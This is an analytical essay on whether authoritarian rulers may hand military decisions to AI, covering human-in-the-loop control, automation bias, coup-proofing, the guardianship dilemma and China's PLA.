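# Delegating Military Decisions to AI in Authoritarian States

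## What it means to hand a military decision to a machine

Computers have helped commanders make decisions since the 1970s, but the kind of help has changed. Armed forces now buy artificial intelligence (AI) that picks out vehicles in drone footage, merges reports from many sensors into one map, and proposes targets or plans of attack. Using such software may amount to delegation, which means letting someone or something else make a decision, or settle it in practice, without transferring formal authority.

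An authoritarian ruler cannot be voted out, but his officers might remove him. He needs an army good enough to defend him, yet the usual precautions against a coup (promotion for loyalty, purges, rival forces) tend to deprive him of competent commanders. If he needs military judgement but does not trust his officers to provide it, he might turn to a machine. How likely he is to do so depends on what exactly he would be handing over, and people who argue about this often have different things in mind.

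### One decision, step by step

Suppose an unknown ship is heading for a naval base and does not answer the radio. Someone has to decide whether to fire on it.

The decision starts with sensing. Radar, satellites, underwater microphones and the position signals that merchant ships broadcast usually yield more data than a watch crew can read. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product from the American company Palantir that merges feeds of this kind. The next step is to identify the ship, which could be a frigate or a trawler with a broken radio. Image-recognition models can suggest an answer. Someone then lists and ranks the options, such as warning the ship off, shadowing it, jamming its electronics or firing. Software can do this too. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports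 on one such tool, which relies on AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own. An officer then approves or refuses, and if he approves, a weapon has to find the ship. AI can also be used at this step, though autonomy here long predates the current AI boom. Wood and colleagues point out that missiles able to pick one vessel out of a group are not new.

Decision-support systems are software for the steps before approval. They gather information, forecast events or rank options for a commander, who formally decides. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner et al., 2025) distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human intentions, which nobody can observe directly or model accurately. Software can therefore predict when the ship will come within range more reliably than what its captain intends, but the officer's screen may well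 show both predictions in the same way.

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they can only intervene to stop it, and out of the loop if they take no part once the system is running. These writers mostly apply the terms to the last two steps, approval and firing. But the same terms can describe the earlier steps, and one system can have people in the loop at one step and out of it at another.

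| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | An operator reads the radar returns and marks each contact | Software marks the contacts and an operator can correct them | Software builds the picture and nobody checks the raw data |
| Identification | An officer must confirm that the ship is hostile | The label "hostile" stands unless an officer objects | The label goes straight to the next step |
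| Ranking options | An officer weighs the options and puts one forward | The top option goes forward unless an officer stops it | The top option always goes forward |
| Approval | Nothing fires until someone agrees | The system fires after a delay unless someone vetoes it | Switching the system on was the only approval |
| Firing | An operator confirms the target as the missile closes in | The missile selects a ship and an operator can abort | The missile selects a ship and nobody can call it back |

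Official definitions are narrower. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's examples of such a group include a "particular flotilla of enemy vessels", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If the approaching ship is part of a flotilla that scatters while the weapons are on their way, it is hard to say whether the officer who approved the attack chose the ship that a missile eventually hits.

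Which of these categories a weapon falls into depends on policy as well as engineering. The American firm Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can fly an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Presumably an order and a change of settings would be enough to remove that final call. If so, an authoritarian ruler could loosen or tighten human control in a crisis without buying anything new, and foreign governments could not tell from the hardware how much control humans had.

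### When approval is a formality

Horowitz shows that American policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, although many officials believe it does. The Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that American diplomats in 2016 described as deliberately vague. Even a strict rule requiring a human in the loop might achieve less than expected.

By the time the officer has to say yes or no, software has marked the contact, labelled it and ranked the options. He sees a red symbol and a recommendation, and he may have a minute to answer. To refuse, he would need a reason, and nearly all the information he could base one on has come through the same system. He is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive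 Offloading*, argues that because of this bias, simply placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security.

The best-known example, Israel's Lavender system, comes from a democracy. Lavender ranks individuals in Gaza by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, summarises press reports that officers took as little as 20 seconds over some targeting decisions and in practice confirmed only that the person was male. The figure deserves some caution, because what outsiders know about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel says of a companion system for buildings and infrastructure that a human operator must always approve a strike. Both accounts could be accurate, since a person can approve every strike while leaving nearly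 all the decisions to the machine.

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The existing Pentagon directive covers weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) attributes this gap to the flawed presumption that such software leaves human control intact. Members of the House have since proposed guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). "Materially influence" seems about right as a test, because it covers cases in which an officer formally approves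 a decision that the software has in effect made.

However, human control is not always an improvement. Kahn gives the example of an F/A-18 fighter's catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during the launch, because the flight computer does better and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches and remains responsible. This is a fair point, but a catapult launch repeats the same physics thousands of times, while an encounter with an unknown ship with unknown intentions is much further from anything a designer could test.

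### Who loses the decision

"Letting AI decide" can describe three quite different changes, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A machine can replace an officer's judgement. Software now decides whether a ship is a threat, a decision the naval commander used to make, and the commander either carries out the result or is no longer involved. Russia's new Svod system comes close to this. It merges data from drones, sensors and battlefield reports for commanders and forward units, and Project Ploughshares notes that analysts see Russian officers' inability to make timely decisions as one motive for it. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement expressing the hope that AI will end up "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" in military and political decisions. They also mention a Chinese call for proposals for software to model command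 decisions at battalion and company level. A ruler may doubt his officers' competence, their loyalty or both. The Russian complaint is about slow decisions, which concerns competence and does not establish doubt about loyalty.

A machine can also replace the ruler's own judgement. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two ways this could happen in decisions to start a war. The first is automated self-defence, as when uncrewed submarines from two navies meet and their programmed responses escalate, or when software answers a cyberattack before anyone in the capital has heard of it. The second is decision support, where a leader still decides but relies on a machine's forecast of what the enemy will do. Erskine and Miller expect AI to play a more direct role in such decisions soon, and think this is inevitable. Rulers who guard their power jealously might be exceptions,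 but they can rely on a machine's advice without giving up any formal power. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He kept full authority over the decision, but he attacked and destroyed his own empire.

A ruler can use AI to take back decisions that he had left to officers. Commanders at sea have traditionally had discretion partly because rulers in the capital could not see what they saw. If AI gives the ruler a live picture of an approaching ship and a ranked list of options, he can make the decision himself. This takes power from the officer without necessarily giving it to the machine, though in practice that may be hard to avoid. A ruler can study one ship, but if he insists on deciding about forty a night, he will soon be approving whatever option is at the top of the list,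 and so handing his officers' judgement to the software, perhaps without noticing.

The same family of software can also move decisions down the chain of command. Project Ploughshares cites the analyst Kateryna Bondar, who finds Svod less centralised than the networks that the United States and its allies have tried to build. Russian commanders want it partly so that lower-level units can react faster. An authoritarian army's purchase of a command system is therefore weak evidence of whether decisions will move up or down the chain of command.

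### Which rulers, and whose distrust

Authoritarian governments have very different relationships with their soldiers. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 and classified them by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. In a personalist regime, such as Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, one person controls these and no institution restrains him. In a party-state, such as China, a dominant party rules and also controls the army. In a military junta, officers govern as a group and can restrain their leader. A general whom the other officers can no longer restrain counts as a personalist ruler. There are also monarchies and mixed cases, and a regime can shift from one type towards another, as the Soviet Union did when Stalin gathered power at the party's expense.

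Regime type matters because distrust takes a different form in each. A junta consists of officers, so its members have to worry about colleagues and ambitious juniors. A party can place its own people inside the army to watch the commanders. A personalist ruler has fewer institutions to rely on and more to lose. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death after their fall, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. If fear of their own officers makes rulers more or less willing to delegate decisions to machines, the effect should be strongest in personalist regimes.

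Low trust in an authoritarian state can also mean two things. The public may not trust the regime, or the ruler may not trust his officers. The political scientist Milan Svolik makes a similar division in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, between the threat to a dictator from the masses and the threat from those with whom he shares power. He counted 303 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 who lost office by unconstitutional means and whose manner of exit was clear. Popular uprisings removed 32 of them, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Regime insiders removed 205. (Svolik's insiders include civilians from the government and the inner circle, so this is not a count of army coups.)

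The two kinds of distrust can overlap when a ruler needs soldiers to suppress the public. As protests spread across Romania in December 1989, the army stopped following Nicolae Ceaușescu's orders to use force against the population, and within three days he was under arrest. Most writers on AI in authoritarian armies nevertheless base their arguments on the ruler's distrust of his officers, and Svolik's numbers suggest that officers are the more common danger. These arguments do not necessarily apply to an unpopular regime that trusts its generals.

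Analysts have been asking which governments will want such machines for at least ten years. *Who’ll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, listed the Islamic State, democracies and autocracies as candidates. There are now three main positions on autocracies. Supporters of the substitution thesis expect rulers to use AI in place of officers whose loyalty or competence they doubt. Those who take the retention view expect authoritarian rulers to keep machines from deciding, because rulers want above all to keep control. Others think the type of regime matters less than either side supposes, since democracies and dictatorships face similar military pressures to adopt these systems and have similar reasons to hesitate.

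## How authoritarian rulers control their armed forces

Any prediction of what a dictator will do with military AI depends on some idea of how he keeps his officers obedient now. Political scientists study this as part of civil-military relations, the relations between a state's rulers and its armed forces, above all who controls whom. Two American theories are the usual starting points, but neither fits a dictatorship very well.

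In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington distinguished two ways for civilians to control an army. Under objective control, politicians leave officers to run military affairs and officers stay out of politics. Huntington thought this would produce professionals who both obeyed civilians and fought well. Under subjective control, which he rejected, politicians keep the army obedient by politicising it, for instance by promoting their own supporters.

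Objective control depends on politically neutral professionals who will serve the state no matter who governs it. Such officers are of little use to a personalist ruler, who wants officers loyal only to him. Subjective control covers nearly every dictatorship and some democracies, so the concept is of little help in telling them apart. Talmadge (2011) points out in *Explaining Military Effectiveness* that Adolf Hitler and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, both kept intense personal control over officer corps that fought well. Saddam Hussein interfered just as much in Iraq, but his army fought badly in 1991 and 2003. Argentina's army had extensive autonomy under the junta, but this did not make it more effective.

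The newer theory is about supervision. Feaver's *Armed servants* (2003) treats civilian leaders as a principal, someone who gets another to act for them, and the army as the agent. The agent can work, meaning do what the principal wants, or shirk. Officers obey if they expect civilians to catch and punish them for shirking. Civilians therefore have to decide how closely to watch the army, and the more effort this takes, the less closely they are likely to watch, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains.

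The standard examples of shirking are mild by a dictator's standards. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber 2012) examines General Douglas MacArthur's insubordination during the Korean War and General Colin Powell's obstruction of President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Neither general was going to replace the president, whereas a dictator's officers might overthrow him, and punishing them may provoke them to try. Feaver's theory also presupposes a principal with a right to command. In a democracy the public delegates authority to a government, which delegates the use of force to the army, and *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* traces the problem of control to this chain. A ruler who took power by force has no such mandate, and in a junta the principal and the agent are the same people. Feaver's questions about who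 watches whom, and with what drawbacks, still apply to dictatorships, where the worst outcome is a coup rather than shirking.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli saw the same problem in mercenaries, warning that a prince could not trust a capable captain and would be ruined by an incapable one.

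Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, reports 55 attempts in the Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Attempts have since become less common but have not stopped. Hamilton College's interview with the political scientist Erica De Bruin, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, puts the number at more than 50 for the two decades to 2020. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) noted attempts that year in Mali, Niger, Guinea, Chad, Sudan and Myanmar.

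A rough sum shows how the two dangers trade off. Let t be the chance that an outside threat, such as an invasion or a rebellion, would bring the ruler down if his army were useless. Let c be the army's competence, from 0 to 1, and k its readiness to stage a coup. The ruler's chance of losing power is then roughly

t(1 − c) + kc

The first term is the danger from outsiders, which shrinks as the army improves. The second is the danger from the army, which grows. Suppose that k is 0.2 and that the ruler can have either a competent army or a weak one. (All the numbers are invented.)

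| Outside threat | Competent army (c = 0.9) | Weak army (c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious (t = 0.3) | 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21 | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 |
| Slight (t = 0.1) | 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 | 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 |

A ruler is safer with a competent army when the threat is serious and with a weak one when it is slight. His risk can be written as t + c(k − t), where t is the threat, c is the army's competence, and k is the risk that a fully competent army would itself pose to him. Extra competence therefore helps him only when t is larger than k. A machine that raised c without raising k would change the result, and supporters of the substitution thesis are in effect counting on such a machine.

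The formula leaves out the possibility that both disasters happen at once, which matters little with numbers this small. A more serious problem is that it treats k as fixed, when the threat itself might affect how willing officers are to rebel. It also assumes that the army will fight for the ruler when outsiders attack him, that he knows how large t is, and that the skills needed to win a war are the same ones needed to stage a coup. The last assumption doesn't always hold, since a submarine fleet is little help in a coup.

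### Threats that make armies loyal, and armies that stay in barracks

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power must then face the outside threat himself. In their model, a ruler picks a general and equips his army, the general decides whether to stage a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards faces the threat. The army's chance of defeating either the ruler or the outside enemy is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides.

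Suppose the army has a strength of 4 and the palace defences a strength of 1, so that a coup would work four times in five. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving loyally is worth 0.25, and attempting a coup loses him 0.30. McMahon and Slantchev use the values 0.25 and 0.30 for their graphs. If the outside threat has a strength of 1, the general will survive it four times in five. Loyalty is then worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 to him and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34, so he rebels. If the threat has a strength of 4, he will survive it only half the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. With these numbers, he rebels when the threat is below about 3.3 and stays loyal when it is above that.

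In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always avoid a coup. With McMahon and Slantchev's values, he can safely have his ideal army, with a strength of exactly 4, against the threat of 4, but must limit its strength to about 2.2 against the threat of 1. The problem arises when the general knows how large the threat is and the ruler does not. If the ruler arms for a large threat that turns out to be small, he has given the general the means for a coup, while if he arms for a small threat that turns out to be large, his army is loyal but has only about a 35 per cent chance of winning. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats causes disloyalty, and that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches his generals' own.

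The evidence is suggestive at best. McMahon and Slantchev cite statistical work that found coups less likely during wars and crises, but this may be because troops at the front are far from the palace. Syria fits poorly, because its relations with Israel stayed hostile throughout the 1950s and 1960s, yet officers staged at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970 by McMahon and Slantchev's count. Quinlivan, who starts in 1949, counts fifteen, so such counts are uncertain. Syrian officers may never have thought Israel was about to destroy them, but this is hard to check because disagreement between rulers and officers about a threat is hard to measure.

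In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine questions the assumption that the army will fight for the ruler. Officers can stage a coup, but they can also do nothing while a crowd storms the palace, as Romania's army showed in 1989. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to risk much for the old ruler. Paine thinks this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, more than the threat of a coup.

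If Paine is right, the earlier calculation changes. Suppose the competent army would defend the ruler only half the time, while the weak army, made up of his personal followers, would always defend him. Under the serious threat, his risk with the competent army rises to 0.3 × (1 − 0.45) + 0.18, or about 0.35, while his risk with the weak army stays at 0.26. He now prefers the weak army even when the threat is serious.

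Paine makes an exception for radical outsiders who would destroy the whole elite. Competent officers have nothing to gain from their victory and will fight them. In McMahon and Slantchev's account, the size of the threat keeps officers loyal, while in Paine's, their loyalty depends on what the outsiders would do to them after winning. In Paine's earlier model, set out in *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, a strong revolutionary threat instead pushes the ruler towards a professional army, and the risk of a coup rises.

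### How coup-proofing works

Coup-proofing means taking measures that make a coup harder. Quinlivan studied it in Saudi Arabia, in Iraq under Saddam and in Syria under Hafez al-Asad. Iraq and Syria had been among the most coup-prone states in the world, yet Saddam and Asad each ruled for more than two decades, so the measures presumably had some effect.

Saddam and Asad both began with people they trusted. Saddam gave important posts to relatives and to men from his home town, Tikrit, and married two of his daughters to key officials. Asad relied on his fellow Alawites, a religious minority. But there are never enough such people to fill a large field army, so a ruler who wants one has to recruit from groups he distrusts. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to provide the 10,000 or so lower-ranking soldiers of one division, even if every man between 20 and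 39 joins up. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. The Alawites, at 12 per cent of Syrians, could have supplied at most 14 security men of that age for every 1,000 people in Syria. That is several times what an orderly country needs, but fewer than the 20 that Quinlivan gives for a conflict like the one in Northern Ireland.

A ruler who chooses officers by group can still choose competent ones. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler should appoint the ablest general from the most privileged group and, if still worried about him, give him fewer weapons. Competence costs the ruler nothing, while weapons are expensive. In their model, an army's strength is competence multiplied by resources, so the ruler can offset a general's greater competence by reducing his resources. This may be harder to do in practice.

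Rulers also remove officers they distrust. After seizing power in 1968, Iraq's Ba'ath Party purged the officer corps and made party members regular officers. China's leaders have purged senior commanders in recent years.

The people who carry out surveillance may also rebel. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, nearly overthrew the country's rulers. They then set up several agencies with overlapping duties and had them watch one another as well as the army. One of these, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, which Quinlivan estimates was enough to place agents in every formation and at every level. In Feaver's terms, this is very intrusive monitoring. It probably discourages officers from talking frankly to one another, which they need to do in battle.

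Money helps rulers keep their forces loyal. Saudi Arabia and Iraq could pay for loyalty out of oil revenue. Asad had less cash, so his regime rewarded supporters with import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling. Shared guilt also discourages defection. Secret policemen who have tortured people for a regime cannot easily change sides. A journalist reported that none of the 300 policemen and guards defending an Iraqi prison survived its capture by Kurdish rebels.

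Quinlivan's list also includes good military education, which looks out of place. All three regimes built cadet academies and staff colleges to improve officers' technical skills while breaking up their loyalty to one another. Quinlivan argues that trained officers are less likely to attempt a coup because they can work out how many units they would need to defeat the ruler's guards. More units mean more conspirators and more messages between them, so the security services have a better chance of catching someone. If this is right, k falls as c rises, at least for this kind of competence, and the dilemma is milder than the formula suggests. The argument is plausible but would be very difficult to test, because plots that officers never started leave no record.

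### Rival forces

The most visible measure is a second army. It has to be strong enough to stop rebel units near the capital, though not to win a civil war against the regular army, and it should report directly to the ruler, not through the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia recruited its National Guard from tribes loyal to the royal family and stationed it between the capital and the regular army's bases on the borders.

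Such a force can itself threaten the ruler it was meant to protect. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from one large brigade at the start of the war with Iran in 1980 to 28 brigades later in the war. Saddam could no longer fill it with men from Tikrit, and after 1991 he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary one. In Syria, Asad had put his brother Rifaat in charge of the Defense Companies. When Asad fell ill, the two brothers' forces confronted each other in Damascus for weeks in early 1984, until the brothers met in person and Rifaat backed down.

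Quinlivan studied regimes that had survived, and De Bruin objects that many studies of rival forces do the same. A study that looks only at survivors cannot show whether their rival forces saved them or they would have lasted anyway. De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to assemble data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, and compared failed coups with successful ones.

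De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep rival forces, but that such rulers do not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, apparently because regular officers resent it. Rival forces also make it more likely that an attempt will grow into a civil war. De Bruin examined sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed, to see why rival forces helped. They helped more often because their members expected a new regime to demote or disband them, and so had a motive to fight, than because they made it harder for plotters to coordinate.

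The type of force may matter too. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The review adds that De Bruin could not rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

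Other researchers are more sceptical. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing helps rulers stay in office longer but leaves the risk of a coup high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that the best defence depends on who is plotting, since elite officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities. No measure seems to let a ruler stop worrying about his army, and this should make him interested in alternatives, which may or may not include AI.

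### What coup-proofing costs in battle

Rival forces can have good soldiers and still weaken the army as a whole. Just before the October 1973 war, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to Asad's guards and to two armoured divisions in reserve, so the divisions that made the first assault on Israel had older tanks. The T-62s joined the battle later and in worse conditions, and the guards seem to have lost many of theirs in a single attack on the third day.

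In the thesis, Talmadge asked more generally which kinds of political interference damage an army, looking at promotion, training, command and information. In what Talmadge calls worst practices, the ruler promotes for loyalty and holds back able officers, restricts training, makes decisions himself and stops units from sharing information. In best practices, he promotes for competence, demands realistic training, lets commanders in the field decide and encourages people to report what they see. In both cases he intervenes without giving up political control.

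To isolate the effect of these practices, Talmadge compared two pairs of otherwise similar states: North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq. The two Vietnams had populations of the same size, almost identical levels of economic development and similar colonial histories. None of the four states was a democracy, and rulers interfered heavily in all four armies. The battle studies focus on ground fighting in which foreign forces played little part.

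South Vietnam's leaders mostly followed worst practices, and their army fought poorly despite massive American aid. They followed better practices only in the 1st Division, which fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. Iran and Iraq both followed worst practices for years and reached a bloody stalemate. In 1986 Saddam Hussein adopted better practices, but only in the Republican Guard. Within two years the Guard had won a series of quick battles against Iran, which had three times Iraq's population, and the war ended.

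Talmadge (2013) argues in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* that the change happened because Saddam had come to see the threats he faced differently. In *The Dictator's Army*, a later book on the same cases, Talmadge expects more generally that rulers who fear coups will waste their military power, while rulers with ambitions abroad and less to fear at home will use it well.

The comparison of units within one army is the most persuasive part of Talmadge's evidence, because the units shared a culture and a type of regime. In Iraq, however, better people may account for some of what Talmadge attributes to better practices, since Quinlivan reports that the regime also moved many of its competent officers and soldiers into the Guard and drafted college students to fill the ranks. *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022) uses Talmadge's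 four areas but credits foreign support more than professionalism for Iraq's ability to hold out against Iran.

Bharadvaj and Woods describe how worst practices affected Iraqi forces in the 1980 invasion of Iran. Baghdad sent orders directly to local units and even specified the size of individual trenches. Saddam limited training abroad because he feared it would weaken soldiers' nationalism. Some airmen learned only a few hours beforehand that the attack was real and not a drill, so their aircraft carried the wrong fuel and munitions loads. Bharadvaj and Woods saw the same four weaknesses in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though they were writing only about two months after it began.

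Saddam made the Republican Guard a much better fighting force without giving it much more autonomy. This matters for predictions about AI because it shows that a ruler who needs military competence can sometimes get it from his own officers, if he fears losing a war enough to start promoting good ones.

### Why rulers choose loyal people and then make mistakes

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have tried to explain why a rational dictator would surround himself with second-rate people. Their 2011 model, as McMahon and Slantchev summarise it, concerns a ruler and his vizier. A capable vizier is better at judging the strength of the ruler's enemy, and so at judging when he would gain from betraying the ruler. The ruler is better off with a less capable vizier, who is more loyal and will work for less. He still avoids complete fools, because they would waste resources on enemies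 who pose no danger. McMahon and Slantchev object that the vizier's competence in this model has no effect on whether the enemy wins. If it did, a less capable vizier would be a much worse choice.

In later work, Egorov and Sonin added repression and the passage of time. A ruler who feels insecure jails or kills his opponents. This reduces the immediate danger, but he can then expect less mercy if he later falls, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence when he picks subordinates. Less competent subordinates make a wrong decision more likely, and those who know better have no chance to stop it. Repression and bad decisions then reinforce each other, and a rational ruler can end up in an informational bubble, even in a regime with strong institutions.

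Egorov and Sonin's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Japan's decision to fight the United States in 1941 and Saddam's invasion of Kuwait. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were picked for having ended badly, and elected governments have also started disastrous wars. Saddam's record fits the model only in part. In 1986 he was as repressive as ever, yet he began to favour competence, at least in the Republican Guard. By 1990 the Guard could carry out a large offensive competently, and it invaded Kuwait that year. But the army's chief of staff at the time, whose job was to advise Saddam on such decisions, has said that the invasion was launched without his knowledge.

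## The case that distrustful rulers will hand decisions to AI

Michael Horowitz stated the substitution thesis in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Autocracies, he wrote, "do not trust their people in the first place", so they find it "inherently attractive" to give some military decisions to algorithms and to rely less on humans in war. In a 2016 article posted by CNAS about who will want intelligent weapons, he had warned that looking only at the drones of rich democracies might miss important trends, and the 2018 paper gave a reason to look at dictatorships too.

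This is a claim about incentives and not quite a forecast. Horowitz paired it with a similar claim that democracies can use AI to risk fewer soldiers and ease the burden of war on the public. It is also unclear whether "their people" means the population, the troops or the officers. The difference matters because a program that replaces a colonel's judgement doesn't stop a private from refusing to shoot.

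Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) apply the thesis to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in *China's AI Arsenal*, a *Foreign Affairs* article. They write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and suggest that the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". They base the article on thousands of procurement requests, a type of document they also studied in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy but weaker evidence of why, because the PLA can request planning software without giving its opinion of its planners.

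A ruler might hand military decisions to AI for any of four reasons. He may doubt his officers' loyalty, doubt their competence, think any human is too slow, or want to depend less on soldiers who come from a public that dislikes him. These motives are easy to confuse, but they would lead him to buy different things.

### Officers who might rebel, and officers who might lose

The argument from loyalty starts from McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which a general rebels when ruling is worth more to him than serving. Targeting software gains nothing from ruling, so a ruler can make it as capable as he likes without creating a rival for power.

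China's leader, Xi Jinping, behaves as if he distrusts his generals. In January 2026, according to War on the Rocks, the defence ministry announced investigations of two members of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. They were Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Their removal left only Xi and one of the six members he had appointed in 2022, a career disciplinary inspector who had never commanded troops in the field.

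A distrustful ruler would carry out purges whether or not he had any interest in AI, so purges are evidence of his distrust but not that he will hand decisions to AI. But they can create a need that software might fill. Zhang and Liu were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Xi may have dealt with a loyalty problem by removing them, but doing so may also have made the PLA's lack of competent commanders worse.

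Bresnick and colleagues focus mainly on competence. They think decision-support systems could compensate for PLA leaders' limited combat experience by helping them understand and anticipate an enemy's movements. They contrast this with the American rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment", which they take to mean judgement by well-trained and experienced people. An army short of such people has more to gain from the software but is less able to notice its errors.

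The PLA may also have trouble building good software. Military AI needs data that isn't available on the internet, such as the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons, and Bresnick and colleagues note that the PLA lacks many of these data sets as well as combat experience. Simulated battles can fill part of the gap, but only if their designers know how a real enemy would behave. A military's inexperience therefore limits the quality of its AI, even though that inexperience is a reason its ruler wants AI.

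It is also unsettled whether Chinese officers are as weak as this argument requires. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a long-running debate among specialists. Those at one end of the debate think the PLA cannot overcome its cultural and organisational problems, or that its role as the last defence of party rule holds it back. If they are too pessimistic, Xi has less reason to look for a substitute for his officers. But his choice would depend on his own opinion of them, which outsiders have to guess.

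The evidence comparing machines with people is also mixed. Jason Matheny, of the research organisation RAND, said in 2024 that some analyses found lower miss rates for autonomous weapons and probably fewer civilian casualties, partly because people make bad decisions under stress and in danger. These findings are encouraging for a ruler who wants to hit targets more accurately, but they are very little evidence that software can plan an invasion.

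Another weakness in the thesis is that a ruler who distrusts his officers may distrust a machine just as much. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), by Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, cites experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in which people chose between a human forecaster and an algorithm. They preferred the human even when they saw the algorithm do better, and when both made mistakes they lost confidence in the algorithm faster. In a survey that other military personnel dispute, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald found that American controllers who direct air strikes tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones. The controllers believed that pilots would perform better with their own lives at stake.

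A dictator might instead prefer the machine, because a pilot with his own life at stake can decide that the ruler is finished and defect. None of the people in these studies feared a coup, so the studies show only that doubts about machines are common and that the substitution thesis depends on rulers overcoming them.

### When any human is too slow

In March 2016, days after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, an article in a Chinese military journal speculated about a "battlefield singularity", after which people could no longer keep up with the fighting and would have to leave most decisions to machines. Bresnick and colleagues likewise report that China's leaders fear their chain of command will be outmatched in a fast-moving conflict.

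Speed is a reason to automate whether or not a ruler trusts his officers. Even a loyal and brilliant officer needs several seconds to read a screen, in a democracy as much as in an autocracy. If speed is the real motive, autocracies will automate for the same reasons as everyone else, and the substitution thesis adds little to the explanation.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* argues that a state may accept the risks of automating nuclear decisions if it fears losing its weapons or communications in a first strike, but has little reason to if it is confident it could retaliate. Chinese officials reportedly worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while the reverse is true of American officials. The article connects the Chinese concern with China's investment in decision-support systems.

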